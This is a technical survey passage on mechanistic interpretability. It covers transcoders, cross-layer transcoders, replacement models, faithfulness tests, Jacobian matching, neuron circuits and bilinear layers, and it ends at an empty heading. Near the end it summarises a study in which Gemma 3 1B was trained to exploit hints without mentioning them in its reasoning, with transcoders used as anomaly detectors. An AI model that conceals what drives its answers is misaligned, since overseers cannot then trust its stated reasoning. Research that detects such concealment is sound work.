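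Transcoders of these sizes are hard to see as compressed accounts of a layer. Lindsey and colleagues expect that a transcoder would need an astronomical number of latents, and many more parameters than the model itself, to capture all of the model's computation. In their experiments on one layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, the smallest mixtures of transforms had lower reconstruction error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times the computing power, at the same number of active units. Counting active units somewhat favors the mixtures, because a single transform has a rank between 32 and 512, so one active transform can use about as many parameters as 512 latents.

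On a narrow task, a transcoder can nevertheless be far more compact than the neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17", where the answer should be a later year. In the MLP layer that matters most for this task, they kept only the k latents or neurons whose activations varied most across the prompts and set the rest to zero. For k below 24, latents preserved the model's preference for later years better than the same number of neurons did. Adding the 24th latent, which raised the probability of all years about equally, made performance drop sharply. Even the complete transcoder did not fully match the original layer. But a handful of latents described most of the behaviour, each responding to a range of years and promoting the years that follow.

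### The replacement model

A replacement model is a version of the network with a surrogate in place of its MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues built one by replacing the output of every MLP in a language model with a CLT's estimate, leaving attention unchanged. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* calls this version the full replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in half of the test cases. These cases were fairly demanding, since Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Part of the difficulty is that errors in early layers change the inputs to later ones, so the CLT receives vectors unlike those it was trained on.

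To explain a particular prompt, they therefore use a second version, the local replacement model, which borrows more from the original. They run the original network on the prompt and record three things:

- the difference between each MLP's true output and the CLT's estimate
- the attention patterns, meaning the shares that softmax assigns to earlier tokens
- the numbers by which layer normalisation divides each vector.

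The local replacement model adds back, as constants, the differences between the transcoders' outputs and those of the original layers. It also holds the attention patterns and normalization divisors at their recorded values. The only remaining nonlinearities are the thresholds on the latents. A researcher can then compute exactly how much each latent contributes to another, and the contributions to a latent add up to its input.

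On the recorded prompt, all of this model's activations and outputs match the original's exactly. Ameisen and colleagues construct the model so that they match, so the match is not evidence that the CLT is good. Even a CLT with random weights would match, because the error constants would make up the difference. A more informative measure is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the words of the prompt rather than to the error constants. On a prompt about contacting patent examiners, this share was 0.61 for a CLT and 0.37 for ordinary transcoders with the same total number of latents.

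The resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, shows tokens, active latents and errors, with lines for the contributions between them. Errors have outgoing lines but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches an error stops there. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost everything active on the scrambled words was error, so they could not trace the refusal back to its origin.

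The recorded attention patterns also don't explain why the model attended where it did. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by attending to the earlier "Sally", which followed the first "Aunt". The graph for this case correctly shows information passing from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but not why the model attended to that position.

The replacement model therefore combines latents from the CLT, token vectors and attention matrices from the network's parameters, and errors, attention patterns and divisors from one run of the network. A researcher can remove a latent from this model and observe the effect. To apply the result to the network's parameters, they would need to know which parameter change has the same effect, and there may be no such change.

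### A part that the weights cannot lose

If a surrogate's latents correspond to separate parts of a layer, it should be possible to remove one of those parts and leave the rest of the layer unchanged. Removing a latent from the surrogate should then have the same effect as some change to the layer's weights. This is one way to define mechanistic faithfulness precisely, and a surrogate can fail to meet this definition even when it fits its data perfectly.

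Take a network that consists of a single 2 × 2 matrix, M = 5I, where I is the identity matrix. It multiplies every input by 5. Its inputs represent three features in superposition, with directions 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

The dot product of any two of them is −0.5, and all three add up to zero. Now let the surrogate have one latent for each feature:

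S(x) = 5v₁ ReLU(v₁ · x) + 5v₂ ReLU(v₂ · x) + 5v₃ ReLU(v₃ · x)

On the input v₁, the first latent has a pre-activation of 1 and the other two have −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero. The output is 5v₁, exactly M's output. The same holds for v₂ and v₃, so the surrogate has no error and only one active latent on data with only one feature present at a time.

The training objective would favour this surrogate over a more accurate one. Four latents that read and write along the positive and negative axes reproduce M on every input, using the identity x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). On v₂, however, two of these latents are active, and their activations add up to 1.37 instead of 1. If write directions have the same length in both surrogates, the sparsity penalty is lower for the three latents, and the four fit the data no better.

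Removing the first latent from S gives a function that sends v₁ to zero and still sends v₂ to 5v₂ and v₃ to 5v₃. Suppose that some matrix M′ did the same. Because v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0 and M′ is linear,

M′v₁ + M′v₂ + M′v₃ = M′(v₁ + v₂ + v₃) = 0

But the required outputs add up to 0 + 5v₂ + 5v₃ = −5v₁, which isn't zero, so no such matrix exists. No setting of the network's four weights has the same effect as removing only this part of the surrogate.

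The nearest available edits show what goes wrong. One removes everything that M does along v₁, and another makes the total squared error over the three features as small as possible:

| Input | Required output | Removing all of v₁: 5I − 5v₁v₁ᵀ | Least squared error: 5I − (10/3)v₁v₁ᵀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1.67, 0) |
| v₂ | (−2.5, 4.33) | (0, 4.33) | (−0.83, 4.33) |
| v₃ | (−2.5, −4.33) | (0, −4.33) | (−0.83, −4.33) |

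The first edit removes feature 1 completely, but it also turns the outputs for the other two features into exact opposites. The second edit leaves one third of feature 1 in place and still disturbs the other two.

The surrogate also fails when two features are present. On v₁ + v₂, the first two latents each read 0.5 and the third reads −1, so the output is 2.5(v₁ + v₂), half of what M gives. A local replacement model would add the missing half as a constant, which masks the error but is correct only for that exact input. If the input grows by 10%, the output of M also grows by 10%, but the corrected surrogate's output grows by only 5% because half of it is constant. Ameisen and colleagues compare their local model to a Taylor approximation. In this example, the local model matches M less closely than a first-order Taylor approximation would, since that would match M's slope as well as its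 value at the input.

It might seem that a researcher could avoid the difficulty by dropping the ReLUs and treating each latent as a piece of the matrix. The three pieces are the rank-one matrices 5v₁v₁ᵀ, 5v₂v₂ᵀ and 5v₃v₃ᵀ, and they add up to

5 × [[1, 0], [0, 0]] + 5 × [[0.25, −0.433], [−0.433, 0.75]] + 5 × [[0.25, 0.433], [0.433, 0.75]] = [[7.5, 0], [0, 7.5]]

The pieces sum to 7.5I instead of 5I. On v₁, the second and third pieces together contribute an extra 2.5v₁, which the ReLUs in the surrogate had removed. Shrinking every piece by a third makes the sum equal M, but each piece is then too small to produce the right output for its own feature, and removing the first piece from the sum leaves exactly the least-squares edit in the table.

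This network is better described as multiplying its input by 5. The surrogate uses 12 numbers to describe a matrix with 4 entries, and each additional feature would require another 4 numbers. The surrogate is still informative, since its latents correctly identify three features that occur in the data, but it would be wrong to infer that the network processes each feature with a separate part.

### From the small case to a real layer

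The argument from linearity carries over to any matrix M and any set of feature directions with a relation c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_nv_n = 0 in which c₁ is not zero. By the same calculation, an edited matrix can send v₁ to zero and treat every other feature as M does only if Mv₁ is already zero. In a space of 768 dimensions, any 769 directions satisfy at least one such relation. So if the network represents more features than it has dimensions, the argument applies to W_in, which receives all its inputs from the residual stream, and to the matrices inside attention heads.

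The example rules out a matching edit only because M has no nonlinearity, so its conclusion does not apply to an MLP layer as a whole, which has its own nonlinearities. If the network in the example were a ReLU layer with three neurons that read v₁, v₂ and v₃ and write 5v₁, 5v₂ and 5v₃, it would be identical to the surrogate, and setting one neuron's output weights to zero would remove exactly one latent.

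A transcoder has more latents than the layer it replaces has neurons. The output of a layer with 3,072 ReLU neurons can bend along at most 3,072 flat boundaries, one for each neuron, while a transcoder with 24,576 latents that all switch on at different boundaries bends along 24,576. No choice of weights for the layer can therefore reproduce such a transcoder exactly on every input, even with one latent removed. This matters less in practice because the transcoder only approximated the layer to begin with. An edit to the layer only needs to come close enough on realistic inputs, and the number of boundaries doesn't determine whether such an edit exists.

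Comparing the sum of the latents with the layer's weights also depends on the example being simple, since each latent's rank-one matrix there has the same shape as M. In GPT-2 small, a latent's read and write directions combine into a 768 × 768 matrix, while W_in and W_out each have one dimension of 3,072. Only the product of W_in and W_out is 768 × 768, and the layer never applies that product because the nonlinearity comes between them. Nobody requires a transcoder's latents to sum to the layer's weights, though Bushnaq and colleagues do require the pieces in their own method to sum to the weights, dividing each weight matrix separately.

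The two-dimensional example also exaggerates the damage. Each feature overlaps with each of the others by half its length, so removing all of v₁ changes the outputs for v₂ and v₃ considerably. Random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.036. If a matrix 5I of that size had 24,576 features in random directions, removing everything along one of them would shift the output for each of the others by only about 3.6% of its size. That may be an acceptable error for a single feature on a single input.

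The shifts affect 24,575 features, though. If each feature occurs alone and equally often, the squares of the shifts add up to about 32 times the square of the output that the edit removes. An edit chosen to minimise the total squared error would therefore leave about 31/32 of the unwanted feature in place. Real features are neither random nor equally common, and a removal does little harm if the features it disturbs are rare or the change has little effect on later layers. A researcher would have to edit the layer to measure the harm from removing a particular latent.

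Researchers can avoid the question by intervening on activations instead. They can run the network, compute latent i's activation z_i, and subtract z_i d_i from the layer's output. This is always possible because any vector can be added to the residual stream. However, the transcoder must stay attached to the network, and the intervention shows what happens when something outside the layer cancels one of its effects. It does not show that the layer could have been trained or edited to lack that effect alone.

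## When the surrogate gets the right output in a different way

A surrogate can have the same functional form as the network and still compute its results differently. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example in which the network and the transcoder are both single layers of ReLU units. The transcoder learns the network's method on one dataset and a different method on another. The paper is an informal note from Anthropic, and Olah asks readers to give all its claims low confidence.

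He writes that he had underestimated how much changed when researchers moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE's description of the activations may be awkward to use without being misleading, but a transcoder can have clear latents and low error and still misrepresent how the network gets its result.

### A latent with no counterpart in the network

The network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two neurons per number:

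y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

In the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns the network's neurons almost exactly. Olah used a sparsity penalty that levels off as a latent's activation grows, so it is closer to a count of active latents. With the ordinary penalty, transcoders with spare capacity learned duplicate latents.

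He then made one input recur: p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an additional latent, which adds

p · ReLU(c p·x − b)

to the output, where c and b are constants. This latent is active on p and writes p. The latents for x₁, x₂ and x₃ were still there, but their read directions had rotated so that p no longer activated them. The network treats p like any other input, so a researcher who relied on the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the network had memorised it.

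A latent that memorises a repeated input p needs both the repetition and pressure towards sparsity. Olah varied both and found that their product controlled whether the latent appeared. A simple calculation suggests why. The network's method needs three active units on p, while memorising p needs only one. If each active latent adds a penalty of s and p makes up a fraction r of the data, memorisation lowers the average penalty per input by 2sr. This reduction must be weighed against the errors that the rotated latents make on other inputs.

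To see these errors, suppose that the additional latent computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2). Let the latent for positive x₁ read x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃, arrange those for positive x₂ and x₃ in the same way, and leave the latents for negative values alone. On the first three numbers, this gives:

| Input | Network's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1), from one latent |
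| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) |
| (0, −1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0.6, 1, 0.6) |

A trained transcoder would have smaller errors than this one, because training would find a better compromise than these round numbers. But errors like the one on (1, 1, 0) barely raise the average error if the data rarely contain such inputs, so the average can be low even though the transcoder would fail on data where two of the input numbers are often positive together.

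### Comparing slopes as well as outputs

On p, the network and this transcoder have the same output but respond differently to small changes. If x₁ rises slightly, only y₁ rises in the network. In the transcoder, the memorising latent raises all three outputs. The Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input, shows the difference:

network: [[1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0], [0, 0, 1]]

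transcoder: [[1, 1, 1], [1, 1, 1], [1, 1, 1]]

Olah therefore proposes Jacobian matching, which adds a penalty to the training objective:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between the two matrices' entries, which is 6 in the example. For a layer that reads and writes vectors of width 768, each Jacobian has 589,824 entries per token, so computing it in full during training would be very expensive. He instead multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector v and uses

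‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖²

which is proportional to the full penalty on average. If each entry of v is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the vector (1, 1, 1) gives 12 in the example and (1, 1, −1) gives 4. Of the eight possible vectors, two give 12 and six give 4, so the average is 6. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, can provide these products cheaply.

In Olah's experiment, the penalty removed the memorising latent, although the latents for the three repeated numbers stayed slightly rotated.

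As Olah points out, a network's weights are not canonical, because different weights can compute the same function. Neuron A from the earlier example has input weights (1, −1) and writes along (2, 0). The layer's output stays the same if we double the input weights to (2, −2) and halve the write direction to (1, 0), or if we swap A and B. So even if an explanation has to relate to the network's parameters, we can't require the surrogate's weights to match them exactly.

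The Jacobian avoids this problem. For a ReLU layer it is

Σ u_k w_kᵀ, summed over the active neurons

where w_k holds a neuron's input weights and u_k its write direction. Rescaling a neuron leaves its product u_k w_kᵀ unchanged, and reordering the neurons leaves the sum unchanged. Comparing Jacobians across many inputs also shows which neurons are active together, which the weights alone do not.

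However, a transcoder might match the slopes without learning the right mechanism. A latent that computes ReLU(10x − 9.9) has a slope of 10 at x = 1 but an activation of 0.1, so the ordinary sparsity penalty on it is small. Training could add such latents just to correct the Jacobian. Olah observed this and found that his count-like penalty helped significantly. He also suggested penalising the size of each latent's contribution to the Jacobian.

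If the superposition hypothesis is right, there is a reason not to want a transcoder to match the network's Jacobian perfectly. When a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other features, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one strong direction of response for that feature and nine weak ones for the others. He regards the weak responses as artefacts that a transcoder shouldn't reproduce, though the network could also be using some of them.

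*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared transcoder and MLP Jacobians in Gemma 3 4B, an open language model from Google. Their cosine similarity was about 0.3, where 1 would mean the same pattern of slopes. Almost all of the match came from latents that closely resembled a single neuron. The other latents alone reached only about 0.05. Superposition may explain part of the mismatch, but there is no agreed value that a faithful transcoder should reach. The paper measured only slopes, not responses to larger interventions.

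### Keeping the original MLP

Farnik and colleagues avoid a substitute mechanism altogether. Their Jacobian SAEs, the ones trained with a penalty on slopes, leave the MLP in place. The penalty is

(λ/k²) Σ |J_ij|

where J_ij is the slope from input latent j to output latent i, and k is the number of latents active on each side. Jacobian matching makes a surrogate's slopes resemble the network's, whereas this penalty looks for latents between which the network's own slopes are mostly small.

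With 32,000 latents on each side, the Jacobian has about a billion entries per token, but only those that link active latents matter. Farnik and colleagues derived a formula for these entries that needs only three matrix multiplications and a few simpler operations. In one test, a pair of Jacobian SAEs took 72 minutes to train, compared with 33 minutes for a single ordinary SAE, so the penalty added little to the time needed to train two.

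Making the penalty too strong worsened the reconstructions, almost entirely in the output SAE. At a moderate strength, the latents' interpretability scores were similar to those of ordinary SAEs. The method works on one MLP at a time, and Farnik and colleagues implemented it only for the older type of MLP that GPT-2 uses. They also acknowledge that a sparse Jacobian doesn't by itself imply a sparse computation.

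Theory offers some support for sparse Jacobians, but under conditions that SAEs do not meet. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, prove that one can recover which hidden variables affect which observed ones, up to relabelling, and that a sparsity penalty on this structure helps. Their proof assumes that the function from hidden to observed variables is smooth and loses no information. This rules out having more independent hidden variables than observed dimensions, which is the case SAEs were designed for.

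### Steps that a cross-layer transcoder can skip

Olah gives a reason to expect only limited divergence between a transcoder and a network. Each transcoder in a many-layered network has to predict the true activations after just one nonlinearity. He compares this to sorting algorithms. If two of them have the same contents in memory after every step, they are probably the same algorithm. His own example shows that a transcoder's mechanism can still differ from the network's within one step, but having to predict the true activations at each layer limits how far such errors can extend across layers.

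The argument is weaker for CLTs, because their early latents can write directly to later layers. A CLT can be like a sorting program that shows the right list after every step but computes each one from the original list. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this risk. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, ordinary transcoders showed latents for the city and the country reinforcing each other over several layers, whereas the CLT attributed the city's contribution to latents in layer 1. If the network does use this mutual reinforcement, the CLT's account is unfaithful.

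*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a conference paper that also appeared as a LessWrong post, tests the concern on a small network with known steps. The network receives four inputs, each 1 or −1, and determines whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The researchers set its weights by hand. The first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

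and the second layer computes ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 when both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

With enough pressure towards sparsity, a CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without activating any second-layer latents. Eight first-layer latents acted as a lookup table. Four of them detected the four inputs for which the answer is yes and wrote the second layer's result directly. The real network can't compute the answer without the connection between its layers, but the CLT contains no such connection. Ordinary transcoders trained on the same network did learn second-layer latents that read e, f, g and h.

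The sparsity penalty rewards this shortcut because the penalty depends on the length of all of a latent's write directions joined into one vector. A latent that writes with length 1 to each of N layers has a joint length of √N, while N separate latents, each writing with length 1 to one layer, have a total length of N. For two layers, the totals are about 1.41 and 2.

A commenter on the post asked for a test on inputs other than 1 and −1, because unfaithfulness matters to them only if it leads to wrong predictions about new data. The researchers had not run one. For a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, the network returns 1 even though c and d are equal, but the 16 training inputs don't determine what the CLT would return. The researchers agreed that the test would be interesting, but they consider faithfulness a stricter requirement. For example, two programs can multiply correctly on every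 input even if one uses repeated addition and the other uses long multiplication.

A lookup table is feasible with 16 inputs but may not be feasible in a language model. In GPT-2 small, the researchers found that a CLT often had more than three times as many active latents in its first layer as in later ones, while similarly trained ordinary transcoders had roughly the same number in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all contributions in the CLT's attribution graphs came from the first two layers. Both results fit the idea that CLTs skip steps, but neither shows which steps the network takes.

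They also studied how Gemma 2 2B predicts the word "sell" in a standard software licence. Ordinary transcoders had latents for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing these made the model predict "selling" instead. The latents activated on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. The researchers found no equivalent in the CLT, whose graph suggested that the model had memorised the licence. The suppression result favours the ordinary transcoders' account, but the researchers admit that they can't rule out the CLT's account without knowing the true mechanism.

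Shabalin and Piotrowski report related evidence, which they call preliminary, from two published CLTs. The more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the network, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. The most obvious remedy is to penalise the write direction for each layer separately, which removes the reduction in penalty for writing to many layers. But one commenter on the post had tried something similar on the open model Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active latents were distributed across layers.

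### Perturbing the replacement model

Attribution graphs describe the replacement model, so researchers have to test them on the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) illustrates this with a graph that contains a transcoder latent for Texas. When researchers suppress that latent and add the transcoder's latent for California, the original model answers "Sacramento".

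Ameisen and colleagues ran many such tests. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the graph showed one path for the final digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the sign of the latents for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the final digit. The same intervention on the latents for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 should have given 92. Both answers stayed in the 90s, as expected if the paths are separate, but only the first had the expected final digit.

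Some of this agreement is guaranteed, because with attention patterns fixed, changing one latent's contribution to the residual stream almost necessarily changes any latent that reads along the same direction. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat effects further along a path as the real test. Their successful examples are also weaker evidence than they may seem, because the team often had to push latents well below zero to change the output and usually chose the layer range where an intervention had the largest effect.

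For a broader test, they removed each latent in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the effect on later latents. They then compared these effects with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of latents. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graphs ordered all the effects correctly. The graphs are therefore quite good at identifying which latents matter most to others, but rank correlation doesn't measure whether they predict the right size of effect.

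In the most demanding test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to activations in the whole local replacement model and in the original model, then compared the responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees) have a normalised squared error of 0.4, so most of the error could come from differences in direction rather than size.

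The errors compounded from layer to layer. The direction of the response gradually became less accurate, while its size could become drastically wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation divisors partly cause the errors in size. Ordinary transcoders were about as accurate in direction. Their squared error was lower after one layer, but it grew slightly faster over several layers for the largest transcoders. CLTs were therefore not clearly less faithful than ordinary transcoders on this test, even though their design lets them skip steps.

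### Data unlike the training data

A full replacement model already tests surrogates on unfamiliar data, because errors build up from layer to layer. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds one for FLUX.1 schnell, an image generator, by replacing all 32 of its MLPs with transcoders, without correcting any errors. The resulting images kept the originals' composition, object placement and general style, but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. The transcoders captured enough to produce a recognisable image, but this doesn't establish that they produced it by the same steps as the original model.

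Output agreement can be much higher on a narrow set of prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model chose the same most likely token as the original in 98.7% of cases, on prompts that test how AI agents store and use memories. The paper concludes from this that poor transcoders were not the reason a certain kind of circuit was missing from the small model. That conclusion is too strong if the transcoders could produce the right output in a different way, as the CLT did in the four-input network.

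Close agreement between internal activations can also be misleading. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses transcoders to study how a reasoning model differs from its base model. Training without one part of the objective, called the bridging loss, still kept the error in the hidden states low. But replacing only some of the reasoning model's layers then changed its output predictions substantially more than with the bridging loss. Evidently, some errors that are small by squared distance have a large effect on the layers that receive them. This makes a surrogate's accuracy at each layer less reassuring.

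In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar change the network instead of the data. They trained Gemma 3 1B to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them in its reasoning, then used CLTs trained on the original model as anomaly detectors. A poor fit could be useful here because it might reveal that training has changed how the model works. But a CLT can also fit poorly when the model is unchanged but the text is unusual, as in the scrambled request for malware, so such a detector would need to distinguish a changed mechanism from an unfamiliar input.

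## Using the network's own neurons, or training networks whose weights can be read

A researcher who explains a network in terms of its own neurons has no surrogate to check against the network. An MLP already has the form of a dictionary, because each neuron reads one direction and writes another in proportion to its activation. Some researchers call the read directions keys and the write directions values, and describe the layer as a key-value memory.

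### The layer as its own dictionary

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether learned dictionaries are easier to interpret than this built-in one. They treated the neurons of five language models as if they were latents and scored them on SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for SAEs. For comparison, they scored published SAEs and transcoders, a version that keeps only the ten most active neurons on each token, and layers with random weights. These are some of the results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

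| | SAE | Transcoder | All neurons | Top ten neurons | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Description score | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Probing accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Removal of false associations | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |

The description score measures how well a language model can predict a unit's activity from a short description of the unit. Probing accuracy measures how well a classifier can use the units to detect a property such as sentiment. The last row measures how well removing units separates two properties that occur together in the data, such as gender and profession.

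Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs and transcoders have only a limited advantage over neurons, but the comparison with random weights makes this less encouraging for the neurons. On the description score, the full set of neurons scored only 0.03 higher than the random weights, while the SAE scored 0.10 higher. The top ten neurons came close to the SAE's score, but they accounted for only 16% of the variance in the layer's output.

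One of the researchers also labelled 50 units from each method without knowing which method had produced them, and found a clear pattern in 14 neurons, 18 units from the top-ten version, 15 SAE latents and 27 transcoder latents. Most of the transcoder's lead came from latents that respond to something superficial, such as a particular word. Dunefsky and colleagues had found patterns in 41 of 50 transcoder latents, so such counts evidently vary a lot with the model, the dictionary or the labeller.

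The methods can score similarly and still find different units. Ye and colleagues compared the write direction of each of the layer's 9,216 neurons with those of a transcoder's 16,384 latents. Only 527 neurons matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.9. For 66% of the latents, the similarity to every neuron was below 0.3. The transcoder may have split the neurons' activity into simpler parts, or it may have learned features that the layer does not use. Ye and colleagues say that their analysis cannot distinguish these explanations.

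### Circuits made of neurons

Single neurons would be of little use if every behaviour involved a large share of them, even if they are no harder to label than latents. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 paper from the research organisation Transluce, Arora, Wu and colleagues argue that researchers have overestimated this problem.

They note that earlier comparisons took the "neurons" to be the entries of the MLP's output vector, not the activations inside the layer. In the layer with neurons A and B, the input (2, 3) activates only neuron B, but both entries of the output (5, −5) are nonzero. The output is part of the residual stream, whose axes have no special meaning, so one active neuron can affect all of the output's entries.

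Arora and colleagues tested both choices on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked units by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the highest-ranked ones, and set the others to their average activations. They then measured

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

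where m is the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one, and the subscripts say which units keep their own activations. If the full model has a difference of 4, a model with every unit at its average has 0, and the circuit has 3.6, faithfulness is 0.9. In the reverse test, they set only the circuit to its average and checked that the preference disappeared.

Circuits made of neuron activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of output entries. With the standard method of estimating effects, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE latents. A better estimate removed this gap, and about 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect results on both tests. SAEs therefore aren't needed to find a small set of units that controls this behaviour. The experiment is narrow, though, since it uses four sentence templates with 40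 held-out sentence pairs each.

The better estimate uses a simplified copy of the network, in which Arora and colleagues hold attention shares, normalisation divisors and part of each neuron's nonlinearity at their values on a given input. The copy resembles the local replacement model of Ameisen and colleagues, but it has no latents or reconstruction errors. Arora and colleagues use it only to help choose the neurons, and they run their tests on the original network.

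The connections were less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 links between those neurons to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. That is too many links for a person to look through, though 200 neurons would be manageable.

The researchers also repeated a well-known study of how a model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas, which had used CLTs on a different model. In Llama, the method selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful automatic descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as in the original study, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

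### Neurons with several jobs

These results do not show that each neuron has only one meaning. In the circuit for Dallas, the researchers set aside 234 of the 257 selected neurons when choosing those with meaningful descriptions. One of the neurons they kept in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'", so it presumably has another function too.

Tests on a narrow task can miss a neuron's other functions. Suppose a neuron responds both to questions about capitals and to chemical formulas. If a researcher tests it only on questions about capitals, it will look like a capitals neuron, and scaling it will have the expected effect. But setting its output weights to zero will also remove whatever it contributed to chemistry. Finding a small circuit does not rule out superposition either. If a network spreads each feature over ten neurons, 200 neurons could represent 20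 features, and a researcher would still have to work out which combinations of neurons matter.

Neurons solve the problem of functional form. Each one has input and output weights that a researcher can edit, and its nonlinearity is the one the network uses. But a neuron may not have a simple meaning, and Arora and colleagues do not claim that it does. They recommend exhausting the neuron basis before using SAEs, and acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They say that an automated pipeline they published later in 2026 largely addresses this by grouping and describing neurons.

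### A layer that is a quadratic function

Another way to avoid a surrogate is to train a network whose weights are easier to read. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, do this by removing the MLP's nonlinearity. Many current language models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron takes two readings of the input, applies a nonlinearity to one of them, and multiplies the two:

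y = P((Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx))

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and P contains the write directions. A bilinear layer leaves out σ:

y = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

It is still not a linear function of x, because it multiplies one reading of x by another. Let w_a and v_a be the rows of W and V that belong to neuron a. The neuron's activation is

(w_a · x)(v_a · x) = xᵀ(w_a v_aᵀ)x

If p_a is the neuron's write direction, a later part of the network that reads along a direction r receives

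r · y = xᵀBx, where B = Σ_a (r · p_a) w_a v_aᵀ

A researcher can calculate B from the weights without running the network. B can also be made symmetric, because its entries in positions (1, 2) and (2, 1) both multiply x₁x₂, so replacing each by their average changes nothing. A symmetric matrix has orthogonal eigenvectors, which are directions that it stretches without turning. If these are q₁, q₂ and so on, each of length 1, and the matrix stretches them by λ₁, λ₂ and so on, then

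r · y = λ₁(q₁ · x)² + λ₂(q₂ · x)² + …

For every input, the layer's effect along r is therefore exactly a sum of terms that each depend on a single reading of the input.

The simplest example is a layer that computes x₁x₂. It has one neuron, with w = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and an output weight of 1. Averaging the off-diagonal entries of wvᵀ gives

B = [[0, ½], [½, 0]]

whose eigenvalues are ½ for the direction (1, 1)/√2 and −½ for the direction (1, −1)/√2. The sum is then

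x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4

| Input | Term for the sum | Term for the difference | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| (3, 2) | 6.25 | −0.25 | 6 |

As with the earlier neuron ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1), the effect of one input depends on the other, but here B describes how. The slopes at any input x are 2Bx, which in this case is (x₂, x₁). They change linearly with the input, whereas the slopes of a ReLU layer jump whenever a neuron switches on or off.

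B also avoids the problem that different weights can compute the same function. Doubling w and halving v leaves B unchanged, and two bilinear layers have the same output along r for every input only if their symmetric B matrices are equal.

However, the eigenvectors need not correspond to concepts. If x₁ stood for "not" and x₂ for "bad", the eigenvectors would be their sum and difference, neither of which would be a natural unit of meaning. Eigenvectors must also be orthogonal, while features in superposition are not. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the eigenvectors hard to interpret when many of them matter.

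### What trained bilinear layers contain

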